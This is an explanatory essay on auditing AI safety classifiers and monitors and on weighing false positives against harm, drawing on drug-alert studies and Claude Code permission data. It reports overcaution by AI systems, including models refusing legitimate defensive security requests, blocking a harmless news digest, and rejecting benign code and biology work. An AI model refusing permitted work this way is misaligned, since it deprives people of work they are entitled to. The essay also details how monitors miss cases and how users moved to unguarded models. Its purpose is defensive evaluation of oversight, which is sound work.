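Duplicate alerts also distort the dismissal rate by counting one decision many times. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) studied prescribing alerts at a network of clinics in and around New York. For a typical clinician, nearly a third of drug alerts repeated one they had already seen for the same patient that year. If the clinician had overridden the first alert, the chance of overriding later ones was 99.9%.

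Text that triggers an AI classifier can cause repeated flags if it stays in the conversation. Suppose a reviewer dismisses 50 flags from one long conversation and escalates one flag from each of ten others. The dismissal rate is 83% by flag but 9% by conversation, so an operator should report both.

### Audits of overridden drug alerts

Medicine has the longest record of checking whether people were right to dismiss alerts. Hospital software checks prescriptions for allergies, overdoses and dangerous combinations of drugs as doctors enter them, and doctors can usually override its warnings. Van der Sijs (2009), in *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reprints a 2006 review of 17 papers in which clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of alerts. The rates haven't fallen much since. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*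 found that doctors at one hospital overrode 92% of warnings about drug combinations, and cites other recent rates of 91% to 96%.

False alarms explain only part of why doctors dismiss alerts. The two studies in the 2006 review that measured false positives found that they made up 36.5% and 39% of alerts. Doctors may also override a true alert because the patient needs the treatment anyway, and in one of those studies reviewers agreed with 95.6% of such decisions. In the other, doctors overrode 48% of the true alerts.

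Later audits found that the share of justified overrides depends heavily on the type of alert. Nanji and colleagues examined 157,483 alerts on outpatient prescriptions. The National Academy of Medicine's *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* reports that 53% of the overrides were appropriate on average, but the share ranged from 12% for advice about patients' kidneys to 92% for allergies. Slight and colleagues found a similarly high share for allergies in more than 150,000 warnings from one health system. AHRQ PSNet (2019), a US patient-safety site, reports that clinicians overrode 81% of the warnings in hospital and 77% outside it, and that independent reviewers thought over 96% of the overrides were appropriate. Patients had often taken the drug before without trouble.

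These results don't show that hospitals in general can safely switch off allergy alerts or should insist on kidney alerts, because they don't carry over from one alert system to another. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that at two Saudi hospitals where doctors overrode 95% of all alerts, allergy warnings were among those they most often overrode wrongly. In six intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, doctors overrode 97% of kidney alerts and were usually right, because a new commercial system was producing trivial warnings about electrolytes that the hospital's old software hadn't shown. Likewise, if dismissals of "cyber" flags were justified for another company's classifier, or for an earlier version of its own, an AI company can't assume they are justified for its current one.

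The Boston audit also shows that most dismissals can be inappropriate even when the dismissal rate is low. Doctors there overrode 2.3% of warnings about drugs unsuitable for older patients, and reviewers considered 86% of those overrides inappropriate. Across all types of alert, 82% of overrides were appropriate. Adverse drug events followed inappropriate overrides about six times as often as they followed appropriate ones, although most of these events were only possibly due to the drug.

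People can also be wrong to obey an alert. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* reviewed 382 alerts, including 182 that doctors hadn't overridden, and judged only 7.3% clinically relevant. The study covered 20 drugs chosen because doctors often overrode their alerts, so 7.3% doesn't describe alerts in general. Reviewing accepted alerts as well as dismissed ones is still useful, because an audit of dismissals alone can't show whether people are acting on worthless flags.

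None of these audits can show whether the doctors were paying attention. If 82% of alerts should be overridden, a doctor who overrides every alert without reading it will be right 82% of the time. In a survey that van der Sijs cites, 22% of general practitioners admitted overriding warnings about drug combinations without checking them.

### Do false alarms make people careless?

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied the cry-wolf effect, in which a false alarm weakens people's response to the next warning. James Bliss and colleagues found that people tend to respond to alarms about as often as the alarms are real. If one alarm in ten is real, they respond to about one in ten.

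Matching is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell the alarms apart. Responding to a random tenth of the alarms catches only a tenth of the real ones. In the running example, 0.9% of flags are correct, so a reviewer who matched that rate would escalate about 90 flags at random. On average, those would include fewer than one of the 90 harmful conversations. Yet this reviewer would have the same dismissal rate as the perfect reviewer, 99.1%.

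Ancker and colleagues looked for alert fatigue in the records of 112 primary-care clinicians from 2010 to 2013. They separated two explanations that people often confuse. One is overload, in which clinicians get too many alerts, and too many uninformative ones, to pick out what matters. The other is desensitisation, in which people respond less to an alert the longer they have been seeing it. An overloaded clinician needs fewer alerts, whereas a desensitised one might respond to a new design.

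The results favoured overload as the explanation. Clinicians' acceptance of reminders about recommended care fell by 30% for each additional reminder per visit and by 10% for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeats. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference. Among six newly introduced reminders, acceptance peaked early and then dropped for only one, a flu-vaccination reminder, probably because many patients had by then been vaccinated elsewhere.

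This was an observational study, so it can't show that extra reminders caused clinicians to ignore useful ones. A doctor who gets four reminders in a fixed-length appointment may have time for only one. Clinicians may also be right to reject repeated reminders more often. Six reminders are too few to rule out desensitisation, which Ancker and colleagues say an earlier study found when responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

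Fierce Healthcare's *Study* describes a two-year-old boy whose record listed an allergy to sulfonamide antibiotics. Staff overrode more than 100 allergy alerts to give him alternative medicines. When a new drug allergy was added to his record, they overlooked the resulting alert and kept giving him an inappropriate drug. His condition worsened, and he later died. The published case study blamed desensitisation to alerts, although one case can't show how often that happens.

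Wickens and colleagues found a different result in a 2009 study of air traffic controllers who receive automated warnings that two aircraft may come too close. Some control centres had many more false warnings than others, but they found little sign of a cry-wolf effect.

One likely reason for the difference is that a controller can check a warning quickly. The aircraft are already on the radar screen, and the controller has usually been watching them. Many false warnings are also understandable, because the aircraft really were converging before one of them turned. A doctor who gets an irrelevant drug alert may have to stop what they are doing and search the patient's record to check it. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, clinicians said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart for another reason.

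Reviewers of AI flags are probably more like the doctors. They have not seen the conversation before, and with five minutes per flag they have a strong reason to guess. Showing them the passage that triggered the classifier, and explaining why it did, would make their work more like the controllers'. This comparison is only an inference from the two settings, but an operator could test it by highlighting the passage for a random half of the flags.

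### Permission prompts in Claude Code

Approving a permission prompt in Claude Code in effect dismisses an alert, and developers approve 93% to 97% of these prompts. Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex. The rate alone isn't good evidence for that, because no classifier selects the commands that trigger these prompts, and most of the commands are routine. If one command in 200 were dangerous, a perfectly careful developer would approve 99.5% of them.

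Anthropic adds that users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes but only 3% of permission requests. Users evidently read the plans, but the gap doesn't show that they neglect permission requests. People reject a plan when they want something built differently, and they want that far more often than the agent asks to run a dangerous command.

Users' settings are more revealing. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and many of these rules allowed almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. While the checks were off, users saw no prompts, so the prompts could not catch anything and there were none to dismiss.

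Anthropic also measured attention directly in a coding study. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers without telling them what the study measured. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers blocked the command in 143 cases (13.6%). The auto-mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

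Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers blocked six that the classifier allowed. It follows that both blocked 137 and neither blocked 110. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, about 5%. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of blocked commands from 89.0% to 89.6%, but would have kept all the original prompts.

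The testers blocked about 17% of the planted commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The testers' decline looks like alert fatigue, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been approving commands quickly from the start. The testers also worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product. Even so, developers with real code at risk would have to be several times as attentive as the testers to match the classifier.

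A classifier that blocked everything would have stopped all 1,053 commands, so the 89% is meaningful only alongside the 0.4% of benign actions that the classifier blocked in Anthropic's earlier test. The 17% miss rate from that test is imprecise because it is based on only 52 cases, which gives a 95% interval of about 9% to 30%. The classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data to outsiders.

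In most of the real misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly judged that the user had approved it. For example, a user might ask the agent to clean up a pull request (a proposed change to shared code), and the classifier would treat this as permission to overwrite the branch's history. Human reviewers make the same mistake when they dismiss a correct flag because of a justification that doesn't fully cover what happened.

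Anthropic said that auto mode was a substantial improvement for people who had switched the prompts off, and arguably a step back for people who read each prompt carefully. The planted-command test suggests that few people read that carefully, at least when the code isn't theirs. The result supports replacing the prompts with a classifier, but not removing them without a replacement. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

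Its comparison of real sessions suggests the same thing but is harder to interpret. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose their own mode and may do riskier work in one than in the other. The percentages also depend on which sessions get flagged, since a mode with more trivial flags will appear safer.

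### What user complaints can show

People often complain when a classifier blocks their work, and their complaints may be the first sign that something is wrong. In April 2026, users of Claude Code filed more than 30 reports on the code-sharing site GitHub that the software had refused apparently harmless work as a breach of Anthropic's usage policy. SC Media, which cites coverage by The Register, says such complaints had grown sharply since October 2025 and links them to a classifier on the newly released Claude Opus 4.7. The blocked material included structural biology, cybersecurity teaching and prompts in Russian.

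Thirty complaints are very weak evidence of the classifier's error rate. If it wrongly blocked one in 2,000 of a million harmless requests, there would be 500 false blocks, and 30 complaints would represent 6% of them. But 30 complaints could equally come from 30 false blocks or 30,000. The number of complaints also rises when a product gains users, the press covers the problem, or the company makes reporting easier.

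Complaints are also hard to verify. In a thread on the forum of Cursor, a coding tool that offers several companies' models, a user complains that "Opus 4.7 is unusable. every request blocked by anthropic usage policy". The user's only instruction for reproducing the fault is to use Opus 4.7, so nobody could label the blocked request as harmful or legitimate. A reply on Cursor's behalf is better evidence, because it says that Cursor was seeing many false positives on legitimate code from other users too. It also suggests switching to another model. Users who switched would have stopped complaining, and Anthropic might have mistaken the drop in complaints for an improvement.

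Complaints cover only one kind of error, the blocking of harmless requests. People who complain say their request was harmless whether or not it was, and attackers who get past a classifier have no reason to report it. A campaign of complaints can therefore push a company to loosen a classifier without providing any evidence of how much harm the classifier prevents.

Users can't complain about a safeguard they can't see. According to a statement that Willison quotes, Anthropic expected very few false positives from Fable 5's hidden limits on AI-development work because it could target invisible safeguards more narrowly. Complaints couldn't have shown whether it was right. After Anthropic agreed to make the limits visible, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers. Complaints could then have risen because the classifiers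 made more errors or because users could now see the limits, and the number of complaints alone wouldn't show which.

Few complaints may also mean that people have given up on the alerts. One clinician in the hospital interviews felt no alert fatigue because staff didn't rely on the alerts.

Complaints are most useful for deciding where to sample. Reports of blocked Russian prompts, for example, are a good reason to measure the false-positive rate in Russian. Van der Sijs's research also began with complaints. In 2003, when she was project leader for a Dutch hospital's prescribing system, doctors told her that it produced too many useless alerts and that they often overrode them unread. She then measured how often this happened and why.

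### Auditing the dismissals

An audit needs a log of who reviewed each flag, when they opened and closed it, what was on their screen, and what they decided. The operator should assign flags to reviewers at random. Otherwise a reviewer who gets the spam queue will appear more dismissive than one who gets the weapons queue.

The log should include the reason for each dismissal, but an operator can't rely on the reviewer's answer. Doctors at the two Saudi hospitals recorded no reason for 37.7% of overrides. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026), 12 employees of a security operations centre reviewed real alarms from their own workplace. They judged 83% of the cases correctly but could rarely justify their decisions correctly. A second reader should therefore assign the reason independently, using the five categories above.

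The second reader of a dismissed flag shouldn't know what the first one decided. Mixing in escalated flags helps, because a reader who receives only dismissed ones knows that a colleague thought they were all harmless. At the Boston hospital, two pharmacists independently applied written criteria to each override and agreed in 92% of cases. The reviewers who judged whether a patient had been harmed weren't told whether the override had been appropriate.

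The second reader can usefully give two verdicts, one based only on the screen the original reviewer saw and another after seeing everything the company knows about the case. If the dismissal looks reasonable from the screen but wrong with the full information, the reviewer needed more context, and training won't help. If it looks wrong from the screen alone, the reviewer made a mistake.

The sample should cover each type of flag, since an average can hide differences as large as those between kidney and allergy alerts. It should also cover each reviewer. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* took eight random overrides from each of the 62 clinicians who most often overrode warnings about drug combinations, so the busiest clinicians didn't dominate the result. The study's reviewers considered 68% of the 496 overrides appropriate, so even the heaviest overriders were usually right. An operator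 should also include some reviewers with low dismissal rates, because the heaviest dismissers don't represent everyone.

A random sample of dismissed flags can easily miss the harmful conversations among them. The reviewer who overlooked 30 of the 90 harmful conversations dismissed 10,029 flags in total, and a second reader who checked 400 of those at random would have a 30% chance of finding none of the 30. Reading the dismissals with the highest classifier scores first improves the odds, but the operator can learn more by planting test cases whose correct answer is already known.

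If the operator plants 100 harmful conversations over several months and the reviewers escalate 67, the reviewers' estimated catch rate is 67%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 57% to 75%. The planted cases should include difficult ones, look like ordinary flags and reach reviewers through the normal queue. They must not lead to action against a real account, and the operator should exclude them when calculating the classifier's precision.

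Planting 100 harmful cases among the original 10,089 flags to test reviewers raises the share of correct flags from 0.9% to 1.9%. If people match their responses to an alarm's reliability, reviewers will become more alert, and the test will overstate how well they perform on ordinary days. Spreading the planted cases over a longer period reduces this effect, but it takes longer to get a precise answer.

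**Response time and dismissal rate by reviewer.** A reviewer who closes a 3,000-word conversation in four seconds hasn't read it. That may be fine if the conversation duplicates a case the reviewer has already examined, so the operator should compare times within each type of flag. The operator can then use the planted cases to check whether fast reviewers miss more than slow ones. If they miss no more, the fast reviewers may simply be experienced.

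Reviewers can differ widely even when their alerts are alike. Nurse practitioners in the New York clinics were more than four times as likely as doctors to accept drug alerts, after the researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were. But a reviewer who has dismissed every flag may be right if there were only a few. In the running example, a perfect reviewer who handled 100 random flags would have a 41% chance of seeing no harmful ones and correctly dismissing them all. Over 500 flags the chance would be about 1%, so a reviewer who had still escalated nothing would be worth checking.

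## Deciding whether the false alarms are worth their cost

In the running example, even a perfect reviewer would dismiss 9,999 of the 10,089 flags. Whether the other 90 justify that work depends on how much harm they prevent and how much each flag costs. An operator can roughly estimate both in money, and writing the estimates down makes it easier to see which ones could change the decision.

### The threshold for a single flag

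Suppose a conversation has a probability *p* of being harmful. Flagging it risks the cost of a false positive, C_FP, such as a reviewer's time or a user's lost answer. Leaving it alone risks the cost of a miss, C_FN. The expected cost of flagging is (1 − *p*) × C_FP, and the expected cost of not flagging is *p* × C_FN. Flagging is cheaper when the first is smaller than the second, which rearranges to:

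*p* > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

If a false flag costs $5 and a miss costs $5,000, the operator should flag any conversation whose probability of being harmful is above about 0.1% (5 ÷ 5,005), even one that is 99.8% likely to be harmless. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) likewise notes that refusing a large card payment can be rational even when the payment is probably legitimate. When false positives are worse than misses, the threshold rises above 50%. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) gives an example in which they are four times as bad, so the threshold is 80%.

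The formula assumes that correct decisions cost nothing. If reviewing each flag costs $5, including the correct ones, then catching a real case saves only $4,995, and the operator should use that figure for C_FN. The correction is trivial here but matters when the harm is small.

The formula also assumes that the classifier's scores are calibrated, so that 2% of conversations scoring 0.02 are harmful. Suppose a developer trains a classifier on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples. In the training data, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that a conversation is harmful. On live traffic, where harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones by 9,999 to 1, the same score means odds of 9 to 9,999, or a probability of 0.09%. That is just below the threshold, so the operator should let a conversation with this score through. The right cut-off for this classifier is about 0.91.

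Elkan proves a general version of this correction. It works only if the share of harmful conversations changes while harmful and harmless conversations each look the same as before, and attackers who learn new wording will break that condition. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that when scores are calibrated, an operator knows how to move the threshold as the base rate or the costs change. But calibration is hard to check at such low probabilities, because 1,000 conversations that each have a 0.1% chance of being harmful contain only one harmful conversation on average.

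*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) notes that overconfident scores make a fixed threshold unreliable. It considers passing uncertain cases to a person instead of automatically allowing or refusing them. Suppose a wrongful refusal costs $20, a review costs $5, a miss costs $5,000, and reviewers never make mistakes. The cheapest policy is then to allow conversations with less than a 0.1% chance of being harmful, refuse those above 75%, and send the rest to a reviewer. Reviewers do make mistakes, which narrows the range worth reviewing at both ends.

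### Testing a whole monitor

The threshold rule applies to one conversation at a time. To decide whether to keep a monitor at all, an operator has to compare the total cost of its flags with the total harm it prevents. Dividing both by the number of flags gives a simple test. The monitor is worth keeping if:

precision × loss averted per catch × share of catches no other safeguard makes > cost per flag

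In the running example, precision is 0.89%. Suppose each catch averts a loss of $5,000 and each flag costs $5, which is five minutes of a reviewer's time at $60 an hour. If no other safeguard would have made any of the 90 catches, the monitor averts about $44 in losses per flag, well above the $5 cost, even though 99% of its flags are false. If other safeguards would have made 95% of the catches, it averts only about $2 per flag, which is less than the cost. The monitor breaks even if just over ten of the 90 catches are ones no other safeguard would have made.

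The share of catches that no other safeguard would have made matters as much as precision, but a dashboard that counts flags doesn't show it. A company can estimate this share by logging every safeguard's result on the same traffic, as Cloudflare does with its firewall detections. These safeguards include the model itself. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* treats the model's safety training as the first layer of defence and an external monitor as the second. If the model would have refused 60 of the 90 harmful requests anyway, the monitor's return falls to about $15 per flag, unless the flags also lead the company to close dangerous accounts.

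If two monitors make the same 90 catches, neither has a unique catch, so both fail the test. Removing both would lose all 90 catches, so an operator should remove one safeguard at a time and recalculate before removing another.

The loss averted per catch is also smaller than the harm itself, because a catch doesn't always prevent it. A banned attacker may open another account or use another model. The flag may also come too late. In one of the benchmark's examples, at message 25 an agent commits to sending a phishing email, and at message 68 it sends the stolen data to the attacker. A monitor that first fires at message 71 detects the attack only after the data has been sent.

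A monitor can pass this test even if many of its flags aren't worth reading, because the test uses average precision. Suppose the 90 catches fall into three bands by score:

| Flags, ranked by score | Harmful conversations | Return per flag |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1,000 | 60 | $300 |
| Next 4,089 | 28 | $34 |
| Bottom 5,000 | 2 | $2 |

Raising the threshold to drop the bottom 5,000 flags would save $25,000 of reviewers' time but add $10,000 in losses. The same check is useful before retiring a monitor that fails. If other safeguards would also catch 95% of what the monitor catches in every band, the top 1,000 flags still return $15 each, so the operator should keep those and drop the rest. The overlap with other safeguards is probably greatest among the top flags, where the harm is most obvious, so the operator needs to measure it in each band.

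### When staff can't read every flag

The calculations so far assume that somebody reads every flag. Suppose staff can read only 1,000 of the 10,089 flags and choose them at random. They will find about 9 of the 90 harmful conversations that the classifier caught. Since there are 100 harmful conversations in total, staff will find only about 9% of them, even though the classifier flagged 90%.

When staff read a random sample of the flagged conversations, making the classifier more sensitive can reduce the number of harmful ones they find. If a lower threshold catches 95 harmful conversations but also flags 3% of the harmless ones, it produces about 30,000 flags, and staff who read 1,000 of them at random find only about three harmful conversations. The better classifier from the earlier example flags 0.05% of harmless conversations and produces about 590 flags in total, so staff can read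 them all and find all 90 harmful conversations it caught.

In the table above, the top 1,000 flags contain 60 harmful conversations, so reading the highest-scoring flags first raises the working detection rate from 9% to 60% with the same staff and classifier. Lowering the threshold then does not reduce that rate, because the extra flags rank below the ones that staff read.

Calibration matters less when review capacity is fixed. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), which studies how to select a model's answers for review, points out that only the order of the scores then affects the choice. A classifier whose scores are all ten times too high produces the same queue as one with accurate scores. Ties do matter, because if a monitor scores conversations from 1 to 10 and gives 5,000 of them a 10, staff with time to review 1,000 have to choose among them at random.

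Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices*, distinguish decisions made independently, for which the threshold formula works, from decisions in which cases compete for a fixed number of places. An operator who treats review capacity as fixed should check whether it could be expanded. Reading the middle band of 4,089 flags would cost about $20,000 and avert $140,000 of losses, so hiring more reviewers would be worthwhile.

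A false-positive limit used in research can be too high for a deployed monitor. The benchmark compares monitors by their detection rates at a false-positive rate below 10%. On a million conversations, a 10% rate would produce about 100,000 false flags, which would take more than 8,000 hours to read.

It is sometimes better to review a less likely harm first. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) rank answers by review value, which is the estimated chance that an answer is wrong, multiplied by how fixable and how serious the error is, and divided by the cost of review. They tested this on 720 answers to financial and scientific questions, half of them wrong, when only 144 could be reviewed. Ranking by risk alone found almost as many wrong answers as ranking by review value. But about 102 of the wrong answers found using review value could be corrected from the available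 evidence, compared with 43 of those found using risk alone.

The errors were planted, and none involved misuse, so the size of the gain may not carry over to misuse flags. The method also left more of the serious errors unreviewed because it favoured ones that were easy to fix, and this would matter more for misuse. An operator ranking misuse flags should be careful about giving a dangerous case low priority just because it's hard to resolve.

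Suppose one flag has a 20% chance of being a $1,000 fraud. Reviewing it takes five minutes and gives staff a 90% chance of preventing the loss if the fraud is real, so the review averts an expected $36 of losses per minute. Another flag has a 1% chance of being an attack that would cost $500,000. Reviewing it takes 25 minutes and gives staff a 50% chance of preventing the attack if it's real. That averts an expected $100 per minute, so staff should read the second flag first. They should still read a few flags at random to check the ranking.

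### Does a possible catastrophe justify almost any number of false alarms?

A loss of $5,000 is plausible for fraud. For a biological weapon it could be many millions of times greater, and some people conclude that almost any number of false positives is then acceptable. The argument needs six premises:

1. The model could help someone cause a catastrophe in a way that no other available tool could. Anthropic says its assessments show that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor capabilities they couldn't find anywhere else.
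2. Somebody would try. Anthropic cites the US Intelligence Community's 2026 threat assessment, which says that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes.
3. A strict classifier would stop some attempts that would otherwise succeed, including those disguised as ordinary research.
4. The loss would be so large that a small fall in its probability outweighs the cost of all the false positives together.
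5. Each false positive costs little, and the user can recover from it.
6. No cheaper safeguard would reduce the probability as much.

Anthropic made a more modest case for blocking nearly all biology queries at launch. It called the false positives a trade-off and didn't claim that their number was irrelevant.

Taken literally, the argument supports flagging every conversation, which amounts to not offering the model at all. If a miss costs $100 billion and a false positive costs $5, then under the threshold formula an operator should flag any conversation with more than a one in 20 billion chance of being harmful. Nobody can estimate a probability that small, so the safe choice is to flag everything, and the formula can't help the operator choose between a strict classifier and a moderate one.

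Comparing the two classifiers directly is more useful. Suppose the strict one produces 10 million more false positives a year, at a total cost of $50 million. The extra strictness is worth that cost if it lowers the yearly chance of an attack using this model that causes $100 billion in damage by at least one in 2,000. If that chance is one in 1,000, the extra strictness has to halve it. If it is one in 10,000, even eliminating it wouldn't be worth $50 million. The argument therefore depends on the second and third premises as much as on the size of the loss.

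**Users can move to unguarded models.** In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, was investigating an intrusion by AI agents that had left a log of more than 17,000 events. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that commercial models' guardrails blocked the analysis because it involved submitting real attack commands. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run on their own servers. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* now advises security teams to test commercial models on real malicious material before an incident and keep a local model ready.

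When users leave, the company can no longer see any of their traffic, including the harmful part. Attackers can also switch to another model. If half the attackers a classifier blocks would succeed elsewhere, each catch prevents half as much loss on average, which weakens the first premise.

This objection is strong only for tasks that open models already do well. GLM-5.2 was good enough to analyse logs, but that doesn't mean it could replace Fable 5 in designing a pathogen. Hugging Face itself says that its experience isn't an argument against safeguards on hosted models. The company has to check again as open models improve.

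Some users respond to false alarms by moving to another model with safeguards. Mike Loukides, who compiles a monthly list of technology trends, used an automated task to produce a daily news digest. Claude Sonnet 5's safeguards blocked it because the description of a news site included the words "vulnerabilities, exploits, threat reporting". After he changed the wording, he still couldn't get the original session to do anything, although a new one worked. The task also ran on the smaller Claude Haiku, and a very similar one ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6. His case shows that a false positive can disrupt more than one answer, though blocking his task prevented nothing.

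**False positives can block work that prevents harm.** *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 legitimate requests from a competition in which students defend computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the requests overall, 43.8% of those about making systems harder to attack, and 34.3% of those about analysing malware. These refusals came from 2024 models rather than separate classifiers, and the count includes vague answers, so the rates don't describe current classifiers. They do show that errors can affect defenders most.

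Anthropic said in August 2026 that Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development. It also said that beneficial work in biology is hard to separate from dangerous work. For example, scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, from toxic components of snake venom.

These cases challenge the fifth premise. Suppose one in 10,000 of the 10 million extra false positives delays work worth $100,000. That adds $100 million to the yearly cost, so the strict classifier now has to lower the chance of catastrophe by three times as much to justify its cost. If some of the blocked work would have prevented a pandemic or a major cyberattack, either the strict classifier or a looser one could lead to a catastrophe, and multiplying the chance of only one of those catastrophes by a huge loss no longer shows which classifier is better.

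Companies can reply that they don't have to treat all users alike. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) says that when errors do more harm in some cases than in others, each case can have its own threshold. A hospital's verified security team is less likely than an anonymous user to mean harm, and refusing its request does more damage. Both are reasons to give the team a higher threshold. Anthropic has a verification programme for life scientists. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that the newer model's cyber safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives, partly because the company now lets users search for software vulnerabilities.

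Verification has to happen outside the conversation, because anyone can claim to be authorised. Campbell and colleagues found that the models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation and 11.6% of those that didn't. When they removed the mentions of authorisation from those requests, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%.

Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, suggest another way to reduce the burden of false alarms. They would judge a request by its technical content instead of its stated purpose. They would weigh how much the request would contribute to an attack, and how severe that attack could be, against its value to defenders and how often legitimate users ask for it. They also observe that a small fraction of cyberattacks cause a disproportionate share of the harm, which supports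 being strictest with requests that could contribute to the worst attacks rather than accepting false positives everywhere.

**Reviewers have limited time.** If people have to read the flags, extra false positives can lower the chance of finding a catastrophic case, as the example with 30,000 flags showed. Reviewers who see too many flags may also respond less well to each one. The third premise then fails. A classifier that blocks or reroutes requests automatically doesn't need a reviewer for each flag, but users will appeal, and somebody has to read the appeals. Ranking the flags also helps if the catastrophic cases score highly.

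**Nobody knows how large the loss would be.** If one expert estimates $1 billion and another $1 trillion, the average is about $500 billion, which depends almost entirely on the higher guess. Flores and colleagues recommend evaluating classifiers over a range of cost ratios when people disagree about the costs. The Brier score, a common measure, gives equal weight to every ratio, including those where a false positive is worse than a miss. For catastrophic harms, a miss is so much worse than a false positive that almost all the plausible ratios are close to zero, so the operator should average over those.

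Instead of estimating the loss that a catch averts, the operator can often work out how large it would have to be to justify the monitor. In the running example, the monitor breaks even at an average of $560 averted per catch if all the catches are unique, or about $11,200 if only 5% are. People who disagree about whether a catch is worth $50,000 or $5 million can still agree to keep the monitor. If the plausible range includes the break-even point, better evidence about the loss is worth gathering.

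**Costs and benefits need the same baseline.** Elkan criticises a well-known bank-loan dataset in which refusing a good customer costs 1 and refusing a bad one costs nothing. The bank has the same amount of money after either refusal, so the cost of 1 is a missed profit, measured from a different baseline.

A similar mistake is easy to make when judging a cautious launch. Compared with delaying Fable 5, blocking biology queries took nothing away from biologists, since they wouldn't have had the model anyway. But it also prevented no additional misuse, since a delay would have prevented it too. Compared with releasing the model unguarded, the classifier prevented more harm but also took much more away from biologists. Either comparison is reasonable, but combining the benefit from the second with the loss to biologists from the first makes the classifier look better than it is.

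The argument justifies many false positives on the narrow set of requests where the model offers dangerous help that people can't get elsewhere. It gets weaker as the classifier covers more topics, because the added false positives still do some harm, but tolerating them is less likely to prevent any.

### Monitors that have caught nothing

The test for keeping a monitor gives a return of zero if the monitor has never caught anything. That can be misleading, because some of the monitor's value may come from deterring attacks or catching future ones.

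The first kind of value is deterrence. Elkan notes that refusing a fraudulent payment may prevent further fraud and lead to an arrest, so its benefit can exceed the amount of the payment. A monitor may similarly discourage attempts at misuse, but only if people know or suspect that it exists. A hidden monitor can't do this, though it may catch more people who are off their guard.

The available evidence for deterrence is weak. *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, a Tom's Guide article relaying a New York Times report, describes users who reached Claude from an unsupported region through US-based servers and obscured what they were working on. One wanted help with a grant proposal to modify the chikungunya virus. They evidently expected some kind of check but tried anyway. They may have been avoiding the regional ban more than the biology safeguards.

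Anthropic couldn't determine whether these researchers meant harm, so it is hard to say how much catching them was worth. An operator who thinks a flagged project had a one in ten chance of being malicious should value catching it at a tenth of the loss a malicious project would have caused.

For less serious harms, a company could test deterrence directly. It might announce a spam monitor in some regions and run the same monitor silently in others, then compare the number of spam attempts. A fall in attempts in the regions with the announcement would be evidence of deterrence, unless spammers had just changed their wording to avoid detection.

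The second kind of value resembles insurance. Suppose experts expect one serious attack every 20 years, with a loss of $100 million, and a monitor would stop 90% of such attacks that nothing else would stop. The monitor would prevent an expected $4.5 million in losses a year. There's an 86% chance of no attack in its first three years, so if it cost $500,000 a year, catching nothing in that time wouldn't be a reason to remove it. A company that couldn't survive the loss might reasonably pay more than $4.5 million a year.

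But a monitor may also catch nothing because it is broken, or because nobody will attempt the attack it guards against. Planted test cases can rule out the first possibility. Anyone could defend a useless monitor as insurance, so to address the second, whoever wants to keep the monitor should name the attack it is there to stop, estimate how often that attack might occur, and explain why no other safeguard would catch it.

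### Choosing what to do

The table below combines these tests. Its figures are based on the running example, with a cost of $5 per flag unless noted. If the harm could be severe and irreversible and the estimates are too uncertain to decide, it's safer to keep the classifier running while collecting better evidence.

| Decision | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | Flags in every score band return more than they cost, or the classifier has a specific and tested insurance value | All 90 catches are unique, and even the lowest-scoring flags return more than $5 each |
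| Tune | The classifier passes overall, but flags from some score bands, topics or user groups cost more than they return | The bottom 5,000 flags return $2 each, so the operator raises the threshold |
| Demote to logging | Blocking costs users more than it saves, and staff can still prevent most of the harm by acting later | A block costs $60 in lost work but averts only $44, while reading a log entry costs $5 |
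| Replace | The harm matters, and a tested alternative catches the same cases with fewer false positives | A new classifier makes the same 90 catches with about 590 flags, which return over $760 each |
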